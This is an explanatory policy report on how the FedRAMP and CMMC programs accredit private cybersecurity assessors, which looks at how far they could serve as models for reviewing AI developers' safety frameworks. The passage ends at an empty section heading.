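# FedRAMP and CMMC accredited assessors as models for reviewing AI safety frameworks

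## What are FedRAMP and CMMC, and why compare AI review with them?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) are United States government programs that check the cybersecurity of private suppliers. FedRAMP covers cloud services, the computing, storage and software that agencies rent over the internet, and lets many agencies use the results of one review. CMMC covers companies that work for the Defense Department, and checks whether they protect the sensitive but unclassified information that comes with the work. In both programs, private firms do much of the checking. The supplier hires and pays the firm, but a separate body decides which firms are qualified.

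FedRAMP began moving to a new rulebook, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, on July 4, 2026. The rulebook becomes mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*. CMMC is less settled. On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department suspended the phase that would have made private certification mandatory for many contractors, and its reform task force has since outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

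Developers of the most capable AI systems sell to the federal government, and several have written policies on how they will handle dangerous capabilities. If federal contracts required such a policy, someone would have to review it. FedRAMP and CMMC show how the government has given accredited private firms a comparable job, and how well that has worked.

### One cloud service, many reviews

Before a federal agency can use a new computer system, an agency official must review the risks and formally accept them, a decision called an authorization to operate. This made sense for systems that an agency built for itself, but it created a lot of repeated work for cloud services. If twelve agencies wanted the same email service, twelve security teams examined the same data centers, and the supplier answered twelve sets of questions.

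Steven VanRoekel, then the federal Chief Information Officer, founded FedRAMP on December 8, 2011 with a memorandum, *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments*. In it, VanRoekel (2011) blamed the existing process for duplicated effort, inconsistency and wasted money, which FedRAMP was meant to end. In outline, the government would set one set of security requirements for cloud services, and a private firm, called a third-party assessment organization (3PAO), would test each service against them. The results would go into a package that included at least the supplier's security plan, the assessor's report, a list of weaknesses with dates for fixing them, and a plan for monitoring the service afterwards. A board of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (the agency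 that buys and runs shared services for the rest of the government) would review the package and could grant a provisional authorization. Any other agency could then get the package from a shared repository and use it to make its own authorization decision.

Little of the 2011 program survives in its original form. Congress wrote FedRAMP into law at the end of 2022, and in July 2024 the White House budget office replaced VanRoekel's 2011 memorandum with Young's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024). The change that matters for a comparison with AI is in who is responsible for assessment. VanRoekel's memorandum assumed that private firms would do it. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* reads the law as making assessment FedRAMP's own job and only permitting it to use "an independent assessment service", FedRAMP's current name for the old 3PAOs.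 FedRAMP still uses them heavily because, as its *Independent Assessment Services* explains, private firms can expand with demand and the cloud provider, not the taxpayer, pays for the initial assessment.

### Contractors who vouched for themselves

The Defense Department had the opposite problem, too little checking. It buys from about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Many of these companies hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not secret but which the government must still protect. Since 2016 the department has required them to meet 110 security requirements, but it mostly took their word that they did. It admits this in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that gave CMMC its present form. By then the department's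 own assessors, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), had examined 357 organizations.

The best early evidence on whether contractors' assurances about security could be trusted is the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), which the Secretary of Defense had requested. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more. Seventeen dropped out, for instance because the contract had expired or involved no CUI. The auditors found deficiencies at the remaining nine, some in basic measures such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. They also found that the department's contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding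 a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved CUI. In the three years or so to June 2018, 126 contractors had reported 248 security incidents.

The audit established that the department had no way of knowing whether contractors had the required safeguards in place, and that safeguards were patchy at the nine companies examined. The nine were a nonstatistical sample, so they can't be used to estimate how common such gaps are across the industry. The audit also did not establish that contractors were misreporting their security, though some presumably were. Its findings list missing safeguards, not false statements, and the rules allowed a company to have unmet requirements as long as it wrote down a plan for meeting them.

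The department announced CMMC in 2019 to move away from what it called "self-attestation", and published a first version of the rules in September 2020. That version had five levels. Companies objected to its complexity, the number of requirements and above all the cost of outside assessments, which was hardest on the small businesses that make up roughly three-quarters of the sector. After about 750 public comments and an internal review, the department announced a simpler program in November 2021, with estimated assessment costs between $4,042 and $117,768 depending on the type. The final rule of October 2024 cut the five levels to three and let more companies assess themselves. Phase 1 of the rollout, mainly self-assessment, began on November 10, 2025.

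### The five roles

This kind of system divides the work among five parties. One body writes the standard that suppliers have to meet. An accreditation body decides which assessors are competent and impartial enough to check them. The supplier opens its systems and records, the assessor checks them against the standard, and an agency relies on the result when it decides whether to buy or use what the supplier offers.

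| Role | FedRAMP | CMMC |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the standard | NIST writes the catalogue of controls; FedRAMP sets how it applies to cloud services | NIST writes the requirements; the Defense Department sets which apply at each level |
| Accreditation body | A2LA | The Cyber AB |
| Assessor | Independent assessment services (formerly 3PAOs), with FedRAMP as final assessor | C3PAOs at Level 2, DIBCAC at Level 3 |
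| Assessed company | Cloud service provider | Defense contractor or subcontractor |
| Relying agency | Any federal agency that wants the service | The Defense Department |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the Commerce Department. The American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA) is a private nonprofit that accredits FedRAMP's assessors. The Cyber AB, also a private nonprofit, accredits CMMC's assessors under an unpaid contract with the Defense Department. A CMMC third-party assessment organization (C3PAO) is a private firm that assesses contractors at Level 2.

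The programs differ in who signs the certificate, which the table does not show. At CMMC Level 2, the C3PAO signs it. Under FedRAMP, the private assessor tests and attests, but FedRAMP reserves the final assessment for itself, according to its official definitions (FedRAMP, 2026).

### Accreditation, certification, authorization

People often confuse accreditation, certification and authorization, even inside the government. Accreditation is a judgment that an assessment firm has the skills, independence and working methods to inspect others. Certification is a judgment that the thing inspected, such as a cloud service or a contractor's network, has met the program's requirements. Authorization is an agency official's decision to accept the remaining risk and use the system.

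FedRAMP made the muddle worse for years by calling its own finding a "FedRAMP authorization". Far too many people took that for a blanket acceptance of risk on behalf of the whole government, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, and the 2026 rules therefore speak of "FedRAMP Certification". The agency that wants to use a certified service must still go through its own authorization, as the rules in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) require. CMMC works more bluntly. Where a contract calls for a given CMMC status, the contracting officer may not award it to a company without that status, unless department leaders have waived the requirement. A FedRAMP certification is evidence that goes to an official who can still say no; a missing CMMC certificate can lose a company the contract by itself. (CMMC also calls a C3PAO "authorized" once the Cyber AB has cleared it to work, which has nothing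 to do with authorization in the sense used here.)

Accreditation follows international standards that long predate both programs. ISO/IEC 17020 applies to bodies that carry out inspections. In outline, it requires them to be impartial and manage threats to their impartiality, employ competent people, follow documented methods, keep records that support their findings, and deal properly with complaints and appeals. ISO/IEC 17011 applies to the bodies that accredit inspectors. They must also be impartial and competent, and they may not sell the services that they accredit others to provide. They have to keep monitoring a firm after accrediting it, and they can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. VanRoekel cited both standards in 2011, and the 2024 CMMC rule adopts both.

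Neither standard covers cybersecurity. A firm that inspects elevators, for example, can hold an ISO/IEC 17020 accreditation. Each program therefore has to add its own tests of technical competence, and a program for AI would have to do the same.

### The technical standards and the CMMC levels

FedRAMP draws on NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for federal information systems. A control is a specific safeguard, such as training staff in security or limiting who can log in to what. FedRAMP has two routes to certification. In the newer one, called 20x, suppliers show measured results against a set of indicators, but FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) still maps these to SP 800-53 controls. Certifications come in four classes, from A (least assurance) to D (most assurance).

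CMMC Level 2 uses NIST SP 800-171, a shorter document for companies that hold government information on their own systems. NIST derived it from the larger catalogue. Contractors were already supposed to be meeting the 110 requirements in SP 800-171. CMMC was meant to verify that they were, and Level 2 added no requirements to the list.

The three levels follow the sensitivity of the information. Level 1 is for federal contract information, the routine, non-public material that any government contract generates. A company checks itself each year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 is for CUI and applies all 110 requirements. As the department designed it, some Level 2 companies assess themselves every three years, while those whose CUI is defense-related must hire a C3PAO to do it. Both groups must affirm each year that they still comply. The department expected about 8,350 medium and large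 organizations to need a C3PAO. Level 3 is for the most critical CUI and adds 24 requirements from another NIST document, SP 800-172, to guard against skilled and persistent attackers, typically working for foreign states. Level 3 assessments are done by the government's own DIBCAC instead of private firms.

Since the suspension, only part of this has been in force. *About CMMC*, a page the department publishes under its current name, the Department of War, states that the program may require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, along with selected government-led assessments. The department started CMMC to move away from self-attestation, but for now the program again relies mostly on it.

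### What there would be to review at an AI developer

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on the dangers of its own AI models. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and the safeguards it then applies. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A developer might, for instance, commit to testing whether a new model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a stated threshold, the developer promises to add safeguards before release, such as blocking certain requests and guarding the model's files more closely against theft.

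If federal contracts required a developer to have such a framework, the government could arrange for its review in several ways. Each agency could review it separately, but that would recreate the situation FedRAMP was meant to end, with many offices asking the same few developers the same questions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier AI models, could review it once for all agencies, in a role similar to DIBCAC's at the Defense Department. DIBCAC's 357 assessments among some 200,000 companies suggest that a government team can cover only so much, although there are far fewer frontier AI developers than defense contractors. The government could also accredit private firms to do the reviews, as FedRAMP and CMMC do, or let developers vouch for themselves, though the Inspector General's audit suggests that self-assessment can be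 unreliable.

The analogy is weakest on who writes the standard. In both cybersecurity programs, NIST writes the requirements that suppliers must meet, whereas an AI developer writes its own safety framework. An assessor who checked only adherence, meaning whether the developer does what its framework says, could correctly pass a company that had promised very little. Checking adequacy, meaning whether the promises are enough to control the risk, requires a standard set by someone other than the developer.

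## How does a firm become a FedRAMP assessor, and how can it lose that status?

A firm that wants to assess cloud services for FedRAMP needs accreditation from A2LA and recognition from FedRAMP. A2LA examines the firm and makes a recommendation, but FedRAMP decides whether to recognize it, according to FedRAMP's help site. FedRAMP accepts assessments only from firms it recognizes.

The current recognition rules took effect on July 4, 2026, with no grace period. They mostly restate older requirements in a new format (FedRAMP, 2026).

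### A year of other work first

New firms start in A2LA's Cybersecurity Inspection Body Program, which accredits firms for cybersecurity inspection in general. A2LA checks them against ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. A firm that wants FedRAMP work must then spend at least a year in the program, according to A2LA's FedRAMP accreditation page. A2LA said in 2018 that the year would give a firm time to mature its management system and gain experience in a similar compliance scheme. FedRAMP's 2026 rules require accreditation through the program but do not mention the year, so the wait appears to be A2LA's own condition.

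After the year, the firm has to meet R311, which sets extra requirements for FedRAMP assessors. FedRAMP helps decide what goes into R311, and A2LA publishes and enforces it. It covers what ISO/IEC 17020 leaves open, such as the size of an assessment team, the qualifications and training of its members, and the use of the assessor's own software tools. The FedRAMP office also reviews the firm, and the firm's inspectors take a practical test.

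This route is slow. A2LA opened it in June 2018 and did not announce the first firm to complete it, Securisea, until May 2020. The waiting year is useful only because a new firm can do plenty of other cybersecurity inspection in the meantime. Reviewers of AI safety frameworks would have much less to practice on.

### The team and the practical test

R311 normally calls for a team of three, or two for some lighter assessments, as A2LA noted when it updated the document in September 2023. A senior assessor supervises the junior assessors, is responsible for the quality of the work and signs off on it. A penetration tester tries to break into the service, with the provider's permission, to find weaknesses.

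The most detailed public account of the qualifications is a proposed revision of R311, which followed a strategy session with assessors in fiscal year 2024. It would require senior assessors to have five years of auditing or assessment experience and two professional certifications, and penetration testers to have two years of experience and one certification. Junior assessors would no longer need certifications, because firms had complained about the cost of training them, and required annual training would fall from 32 hours to 24 for everyone. The 2026 rules give no figures of their own but require firms to comply with the latest R311.

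FedRAMP has become stricter about who does the work. In July 2023 it announced that everyone on an assessment team must be qualified, and that it and A2LA would start checking assessment reports for compliance in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP Requires 3PAO Assessment Teams to Complete A2LA Requirements*. Under the 2026 rules, anything an unqualified person prepares or submits is invalid for FedRAMP purposes, which also penalizes the client who paid for it.

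BCR Cyber, formerly Baltimore Cyber Range, provides the practical test. A team has four hours to read a shortened security plan for a simulated cloud service and check 20 controls for faults in implementation or configuration. This allows 12 minutes per control, including reading time. As in a real assessment, the team examines evidence, interviews people and runs tests. At the time of the proposed revision, penetration testers did not have to take the test. FedRAMP wanted to give them an individual exam with written questions, followed by a practical section in which they would have to find and document faults against five controls on a live network.

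### What accreditation does not test

A2LA checks the firm's competence and procedures, not the cloud services the firm later assesses, so accreditation is not evidence that any particular service is secure.

The assessor's job is to examine the service. FedRAMP's preview guidance for the 2026 rules divides this into verification (did the provider implement what it documented?) and validation (does the implementation produce the intended results?). Assessors must inspect the running service for both, because documents alone can't show that a safeguard exists or works. Verification is close to checking adherence to an AI safety framework. Validation goes further, but it doesn't judge adequacy, because it takes the intended results as given.

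The process is shallow even as a test of the assessor, as FedRAMP admits. FedRAMP's *Finding an Assessor* calls recognition a "minimum bar" that concentrates on administrative capabilities and basic requirements, and warns cloud providers that neither A2LA nor FedRAMP reviews a firm's expertise in significant depth. It advises providers to interview several firms to find out whether their staff understand the relevant technology.

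A2LA, by contrast, describes its evaluation of technical competence as rigorous. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and FedRAMP's probably deserves more weight, since FedRAMP receives the finished work and has no obvious reason to disparage its own recognition of assessors. FedRAMP (2026) went further in a February notice, saying that accreditation and recognition do not assess a company's knowledge of FedRAMP. That looks like an overstatement, because the practical test is a FedRAMP exercise and FedRAMP's own help site lists program-specific knowledge among the things A2LA checks.

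There is some evidence that assessors submit weak work. FedRAMP said it proposed the R311 revision because assessors kept submitting work with inadequate documentation and inaccurate or incomplete testing, so security packages had to be sent back several times. In January 2024, GAO reported that cloud providers had also had problems with assessors, including inconsistency. Neither source gives a rate, so the problems could involve most firms or only a few.

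### Staying recognized

Recognition has no fixed term, but a firm can lose it by failing any of several recurring checks. These are the requirements under the rules of July 2026:

| Requirement | How often | If the firm falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable surveillance assessment by A2LA | Every year | 75 days to correct the problems A2LA found |
| Favorable full reassessment by A2LA | At least every two years | The same 75 days |
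| At least two assessments of Class B, C or D services | Every two years | A corrective action plan, then loss of recognition if FedRAMP rejects the plan |
| Report on foreign ownership, control or influence | Every year, and within 48 hours of a change in ownership or control | No specific penalty |

If a firm exceeds the 75-day limit, A2LA sends FedRAMP a status update. FedRAMP then marks the firm as "In Remediation" on its Marketplace, the public list of certified services and recognized assessors, and the firm must submit a corrective action plan. The limit predates the 2026 rules, and A2LA had begun to monitor it closely by 2021, according to MeriTalk's *A2LA Updates FedRAMP Requirements Policy*.

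The requirement to report foreign ownership comes from the 2022 law that established FedRAMP in statute. The recognition rules set no limit on how much of an assessor a foreign owner may hold, and they let FedRAMP decide what to do with the information.

FedRAMP describes the requirement to do two assessments as the one significant change for 2026. Some companies had paid for A2LA accreditation solely to sell advice, using recognition as proof of expertise, which it was never meant to be. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed requiring every assessor to publish positive attestations from at least three certified services it had worked for in the previous 24 months. After public comment, it dropped the attestations and decided to count assessments instead. This was a clear improvement, because the original proposal would have made an assessor's status depend on praise from the companies it assessed.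 *Marketplace Listing* (2026) still allows assessors to publish customer testimonials on their websites but doesn't require them to.

The requirement is easy to meet because annual assessments count as well as initial ones. A firm with a single client could meet it by assessing that client once a year. For firms that already had recognition, the two-year period started on June 1, 2026, so none of them can lose recognition under this rule before June 2028. FedRAMP will warn a firm when it is within six months of the deadline.

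### Performance standards and the advisory bar

FedRAMP also judges an assessor's work against seven performance standards. Four require the assessor to submit complete documents the first time, write them clearly and consistently, follow FedRAMP's format rules, and deliver on the agreed schedule. The fifth requires accurate and complete testing, in line with ISO/IEC 17020 and FedRAMP's security rules. The sixth, assessment integrity, requires that the provider's demands do not influence the assessor's findings. The seventh, chain of custody, requires the assessor to preserve its own documents and the provider's evidence in a way that prevents tampering and mix-ups.

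None of the seven standards has a numerical threshold, and the ones that matter most for security are the hardest to enforce. FedRAMP can easily see whether a report is late or incomplete, but it can't tell from the report alone whether a tester missed a weakness or softened a finding after a call from the client.

To keep firms from reviewing their own work, the 2026 rules bar a firm from assessing a cloud service within two years after advising or consulting on it. R311 has a similar rule that, as FedRAMP has described it, covers consulting for the provider, not only on that one service. Firms must comply with both rules. During an assessment, they may give general advice but can't tell a provider that a particular design will pass.

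The 2026 rules let FedRAMP make exceptions for limited pilots, and it has made such exceptions before. For the second phase of its pilot of 20x, the newer route to certification, FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment* waived R311's two-year consulting bar, its three-person minimum and its restriction on assessors using their own tools. Assessors who used their own tools still had to document how they stayed impartial. FedRAMP understandably wanted flexibility while it worked out what a 20x assessment should look like, but it relaxed the independence rules when the method was least settled. The people running a new AI program would be tempted to do the same.

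Under the pilot, cloud providers that FedRAMP had prioritized for AI could also ask FedRAMP to do the complete assessment itself, instead of using a private assessor. This assessment covered the security of the cloud service, not the safety of the model behind it.

### How a firm loses recognition

If a firm's accreditation lapses, A2LA notifies FedRAMP, which automatically and immediately removes the firm's recognition. In 2021, a lapsed firm had to start over, including the one-year wait. The 2026 rules are less specific about how a firm can return after a revocation. It must meet A2LA's conditions for re-entry, which may include an extended period of acceptable work in the general inspection program.

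FedRAMP has discretion over the other sanctions. It can demand a corrective action plan for poor work or organizational risks. If a firm staffs a team improperly or breaks the ban on advisory work, FedRAMP may call it to a consultation meeting, require a plan or revoke its recognition. The recognition rules don't provide for fines.

FedRAMP can never restore a firm's recognition after revoking it twice. This rule first appeared in R311 in September 2023.

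FedRAMP's public record gives little evidence of whether it has ever used these powers. FedRAMP (2026) announced no sanctions or revocations of assessors in its changelog of announcements between January 2025 and December 3, 2026. There may still have been some, because the recognition rules do not require FedRAMP to publish corrective action plans or announce revocations. Since July 2026 the Marketplace has shown a history of certification events for each cloud service, but the changelog mentions no such history for assessors. *Finding an Assessor* recommends checking how many corrective actions FedRAMP has issued to a firm, but does not point to a public list of them.

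One Marketplace entry suggests that firms drop out. FedRAMP has put "Currently contracted with a non-FedRAMP recognized 3PAO" in place of an assessor's name, and lists one assessment for it. The entry doesn't name the firm or show whether it lost recognition, gave it up or never had it.

### A market with a few large firms

FedRAMP has no official headline figure for the number of recognized assessors. In November 2026, its Marketplace home page showed a total of 557 certified cloud services but no total for assessors, which are listed individually.

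Those FedRAMP listings show how uneven the market is. In 2026, they showed 111 assessments for A-LIGN, which has been accredited since 2013, and 50 for Kratos. ControlCase had 10, Kompleye six, Securisea four and Baker Tilly three. Insight Assurance, accredited in September 2025, had none.

Two larger firms each claim to lead the market. Schellman (2026) announced in April that it was the first to have assessed 200 services on the Marketplace. Those services would make up more than a third of November's total if all 200 were still certified, but some may have left the program. Shnider (2026), a Coalfire executive, counted in *RAMPCon Insights* how often agencies and other cloud services had reused each security package. Shnider credited Coalfire with 5,950 of 11,738 uses (50.7%), more than the next two firms combined.

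Both claims are marketing, but both could be true because they measure different things. Schellman may have assessed more services, while Coalfire assessed the ones that others rely on most. Outsiders can no longer easily update Coalfire's figure, because FedRAMP stopped publishing reuse numbers in July 2026.

Revocation is harder to use when a few firms do much of the assessing. FedRAMP could revoke a firm with three clients with little disruption, but if it revoked Schellman or Coalfire, it could no longer accept that firm's attestations, and a large share of certified services would need a new assessor at about the same time. The largest firms presumably know this. Reviews of AI safety frameworks would have only a handful of developers as clients, so there might be room for just two or three assessors, and losing one would be a serious problem.

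## How does one FedRAMP assessment come to serve many agencies?

Under FedRAMP, an assessor tests a cloud service once, and every agency that wants to use it starts from those results instead of repeating the tests. The General Services Administration has called this "do once, use many times", according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024). That slogan applies only to the testing, because each agency still has to authorize the service itself.

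### From the security plan to the second signature

In the older agency route, as GAO described it, the cloud provider first wrote a security plan describing its controls. An assessor then drew up a test plan with input from an initial agency, carried out the tests and reported the results. The provider planned how to deal with the weaknesses in the report. The agency read the whole package, raised questions with the provider and the assessor, weighed the remaining risk and issued its own authorization to operate. Finally, FedRAMP reviewed the test plan and report, asked for fixes if necessary, and listed the service for other agencies.

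A second agency skips most of this. It reads the existing package, decides whether the service suits its purpose, and signs its own authorization.

FedRAMP tells agencies never to issue a standalone authorization for a cloud service. Each agency should instead authorize its own system, which uses the service as an outside component. This distinction determines what the agency has to examine. The FedRAMP package covers the provider's side, such as running servers and fixing weaknesses. It can't cover the settings each agency chooses, the other systems the agency connects or the data it puts in, because these differ between agencies.

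### The presumption of adequacy

Reuse would save little if every agency repeated the assessment. Congress addressed this in the FedRAMP Authorization Act of December 23, 2022. The U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* requires an agency to presume that the security assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for its own authorization. The agency must also check whether a service already has a FedRAMP authorization (the act's term for certification) before starting work on one, and use the existing assessment "to the extent practicable".

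The presumption covers only the assessment, so an agency can accept that the assessor tested a service's encryption properly and still conclude that the encryption is too weak for its purposes.

The law also allows two exceptions. An agency head can determine that there is a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond those in the package. An agency can also find the package "wholly or substantially deficient", but must then document its reasons.

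In July 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, replaced VanRoekel's memorandum with M-24-15. The new memorandum limits the presumption to uses at or below the certification's impact level, meaning the amount of harm a breach could do. A certification for moderate-impact systems doesn't carry over to a high-impact one. The presumption lapses if the provider stops meeting FedRAMP's ongoing requirements. An agency that finds a package deficient must inform FedRAMP, whose director decides whether the agency's extra needs justify more work by the program. OMB's example of a demonstrable need is a specific legal requirement that applies to how an agency uses the system. According to FedRAMP, agencies had 180 days to align their own policies with the memorandum.

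In practice the presumption is a default that an agency can depart from by doing some extra paperwork. An agency determined to do its own review can probably find a need to cite. FedRAMP can't do much about that because, according to its *Federal Agencies*, it is not an oversight or enforcement body. OMB, inspectors general and GAO handle enforcement.

The presumption is also set to expire, because the act repeals itself on December 23, 2027, five years after its enactment, according to the text published by FedRAMP. Representative James Walkinshaw of Virginia has argued for renewing it, according to Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP Reauthorization Can Turn Recent Progress Into Lasting Reform*. If Congress lets the act lapse, OMB could presumably still tell agencies to reuse assessments, as it did between 2011 and 2022, but without this statute's backing.

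### A second agency adopts a service

Suppose the Department of Labor wants to handle injury claims with an online case-management service that the Treasury already uses to track office repairs. The steps in this example come from FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization*.

Labor decides what security its own system needs before it opens the provider's package. The claims contain medical records, so Labor categorizes the system accordingly and selects controls from NIST's catalogue. The Treasury's authorization doesn't help much with this decision, because the risk the Treasury accepted was that of losing repair tickets.

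Labor's security team then reads the package. It presumes that the evidence about the provider's own controls, such as limits on its administrators' access, is adequate. It also checks what the certification covers. If the provider's mobile app is outside the certified boundary, Labor can't rely on the package for the app, even if Treasury staff use it.

Next, the team checks the provider's secure configuration guide to see whether the service can connect to Labor's login system and send activity records to Labor's monitoring tools. Labor sets up these connections, tests them and trains its staff. It describes its own part of the work in its security plan, without copying in the provider's package. Finally, a Labor official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for medical records and, if it is, signs the authorization and notifies FedRAMP.

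The Department of Labor does not have to assess the provider itself, which is probably the most expensive part of the process. But even a correct assessment of the provider won't stop a department employee from later turning on public sharing links and exposing claimants' records.

### The sponsor problem

For most of FedRAMP's history, a service could enter the program only if some part of the government was willing to be the first to authorize it. A provider could apply to the Joint Authorization Board, the three chief information officers who then governed the program, but the board accepted only services it prioritized. Other providers had to find an agency sponsor to review the package and issue the first authorization.

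This created a free-rider problem, because the sponsor paid for a review that every other agency could use. Five agencies gave GAO cost estimates for 59 services they had sponsored between 2020 and 2022. Nearly all fell between $69,000 and $400,000 per service, though one reached $706,000. The Department of Veterans Affairs estimated an average of about $380,000 for each of 27 services, or roughly $10 million in total. An agency that waited for another agency to sponsor a service avoided most of this cost. Some providers told GAO that agencies wanted to use their services but not to sponsor them.

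By October 2024, FedRAMP was "a program operating in crisis", according to its own review of the following fiscal year (FedRAMP, 2025). The Joint Authorization Board had been shut for nearly a year and had no working replacement. Nearly 90 services were waiting for authorization, and FedRAMP had planned to complete only 50 that year. A new provider that managed to find a sponsor could expect the process to take two to three years. Only a little more than 350 services had completed it in 13 years.

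### FedRAMP 20x and the 2026 rules

M-24-15 allows FedRAMP's director to sign an authorization for a service that has no sponsor, provided that a number of agencies could reasonably be expected to use it. Under the 2026 terminology, this is a Program Certification. In March 2025, FedRAMP began building 20x as the process for granting these certifications. On June 24, 2026, it released the Consolidated Rules, which turned 20x from a pilot into a generally available route. The route opened for Class A on August 3 and for Classes B and C on August 31, according to Knox Systems, a vendor of FedRAMP services.

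20x also changes the evidence providers submit. Under the older type of certification, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue, a provider mostly described its safeguards in prose. Under 20x, it reports measured results against the Key Security Indicators in machine-readable form. For example, a provider that might once have written that its staff use multifactor authentication can now export the share of accounts that require it, and update that figure every day. Agencies can then see whether a safeguard still works, which they couldn't tell from a months-old report. Automated checks are less useful for judging whether a service is sensibly designed, which still takes an experienced assessor.

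Under the new rules, Rev5 providers must also replace their Word and Excel templates with structured data. FedRAMP hopes to see the end of "artisanal hand-crafted documents".

In this table of the four certification classes, the old levels come from *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The counts come from Will (2026), *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, published on November 3.

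| Class | Old impact level | 20x certifications in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry class) | 7 |
| B | Low | 12 from the pilot, none under the full rules |
| C | Moderate | About 14 from the pilot, 1 under the full rules |
| D | High | None |

Class A is for providers that plan to reach a higher class, and FedRAMP advises agencies not to authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the provider is seeking a higher class. The AI company Perplexity holds the only full Class C certification, which lets the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture use its search service. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Class C certification from the pilot. Will reported that nearly 100 other products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process.

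Each agency must work out for itself how sensitive its data may be, since a certification's class does not determine this. It is unclear how the presumption of adequacy now applies, because M-24-15 ties it to impact levels that FedRAMP no longer assigns. Agencies will probably treat Class C as the old Moderate level, as the law firm does.

FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, and existing ones will remain active until at least December 31, 2028. Class D still depends on Rev5, and in October 2026 FedRAMP was still consulting on the requirements for a 20x Class D pilot. If that pilot runs late and FedRAMP doesn't move the cutoff, new providers of highly sensitive services could have no way to get certified until the 20x route is ready.

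### Reuse, time and cost

The best public figures on reuse date from April 2023, when 300 services had FedRAMP certification and the 24 largest agencies held 1,478 authorizations based on them, according to GAO. That is just under five authorizations per service, including those issued by the sponsoring agencies. The total had risen from 390 in June 2017 and 926 in July 2019. Use was uneven, with six agencies holding 100 or more authorizations and 13 holding fewer than 50. Shnider's 2026 count of 11,738 uses is much higher partly because it includes cloud services that build on other cloud services.

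FedRAMP reported that in fiscal year 2025 agencies issued 350 new authorizations that reused an existing package. No comparable public figure exists for the services certified under 20x. FedRAMP has claimed wide use of the pilot services across government but conceded that it lacks the data to show this, Will reported. Because the reuse figures are no longer public, outsiders can't check how well the program achieves reuse, which is its purpose.

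FedRAMP has become faster, but most of the improvement didn't come from 20x. Before fiscal year 2025, its final stage took more than a year and sometimes almost two. By September 2025, that stage took under 30 days for Rev5, the old route, and FedRAMP had completed 131 Rev5 certifications in the year, along with 13 in the 20x pilot. FedRAMP attributed the change to reassigning nearly all its staff to the backlog and narrowing the final review to checking that agencies had the information they needed, rather than trying to eliminate all risk. Some of the time saved therefore came from checking less. That may well have been sensible, since agencies are supposed to make the risk decision, but it makes the assessor's work more important.

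There is too little evidence to tell how long full 20x certifications take. Perplexity got its Class C certification about nine weeks after that route opened, but that figure doesn't include the time it spent preparing.

GAO asked 13 providers what they had spent to get certified between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled about $12.4 million. These estimates can't be compared with each other or with later figures because they cover different expenses. One provider's $367,000 covered only its assessor, while another's $3 million included staff, contractors and new infrastructure. FedRAMP's review of fiscal year 2025 has no cost figures for 20x, so it remains unclear whether 20x has made certification cheaper. M-24-15 now requires agencies to report what they spend on certifications, and GAO accepted this as fulfilling its recommendation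 to track the cost.

FedRAMP fell short of its goals for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. It opened 20x to the public for low- and moderate-impact services four to five months after its target of the end of March 2026, and it missed its September target for starting a pilot for high-impact services. The number of certified services also seems to have grown more slowly than the year before. Adding 2025's 144 certifications to the earlier total of just over 350 gives about 500, and the Marketplace listed 557 in November 2026. That suggests a net gain of around 60 in 13 months, though the two counts may not be on quite the same basis and some services may have left. Fiscal year 2025 had benefited from the backlog, and in 2026 many providers were presumably waiting for the new rules.

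### Agencies that went around the program

OMB requires agencies to use FedRAMP, but when GAO surveyed 24 agencies for *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), many still used cloud services from outside the program. Slightly fewer than half said FedRAMP had improved the security of their data.

For the last three months of 2022, nine agencies reported to OMB that they were using services without FedRAMP certification, and 14 reported that they were not. The nine included the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs were not among the nine, but both told GAO they had used such services. Either they had stopped by then or their reports to OMB were incomplete. Their reasons for using the services included specialized needs and services that predated FedRAMP. GAO blamed the wider problem partly on OMB, which had not ensured that agencies'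 reports were complete and accurate.

Agencies that use FedRAMP can also undermine reuse by accepting the shared package and then asking for more. FedRAMP acknowledged in 2025 that providers had been forced to produce custom materials and reports for individual government customers. Audits have since faulted agencies for following outdated processes or failing to adopt FedRAMP's. No source reports how often agencies make such requests, and the complaints come mainly from providers and FedRAMP, which both want agencies to ask for less.

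The 2026 rules are meant to limit extra demands from agencies. In the preview that FedRAMP (2026) published in May, an agency must not add security requirements unless its head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. The agency can freely ask for clarification, but it must notify FedRAMP if it requests information beyond what the program requires.

### Keeping a shared finding current

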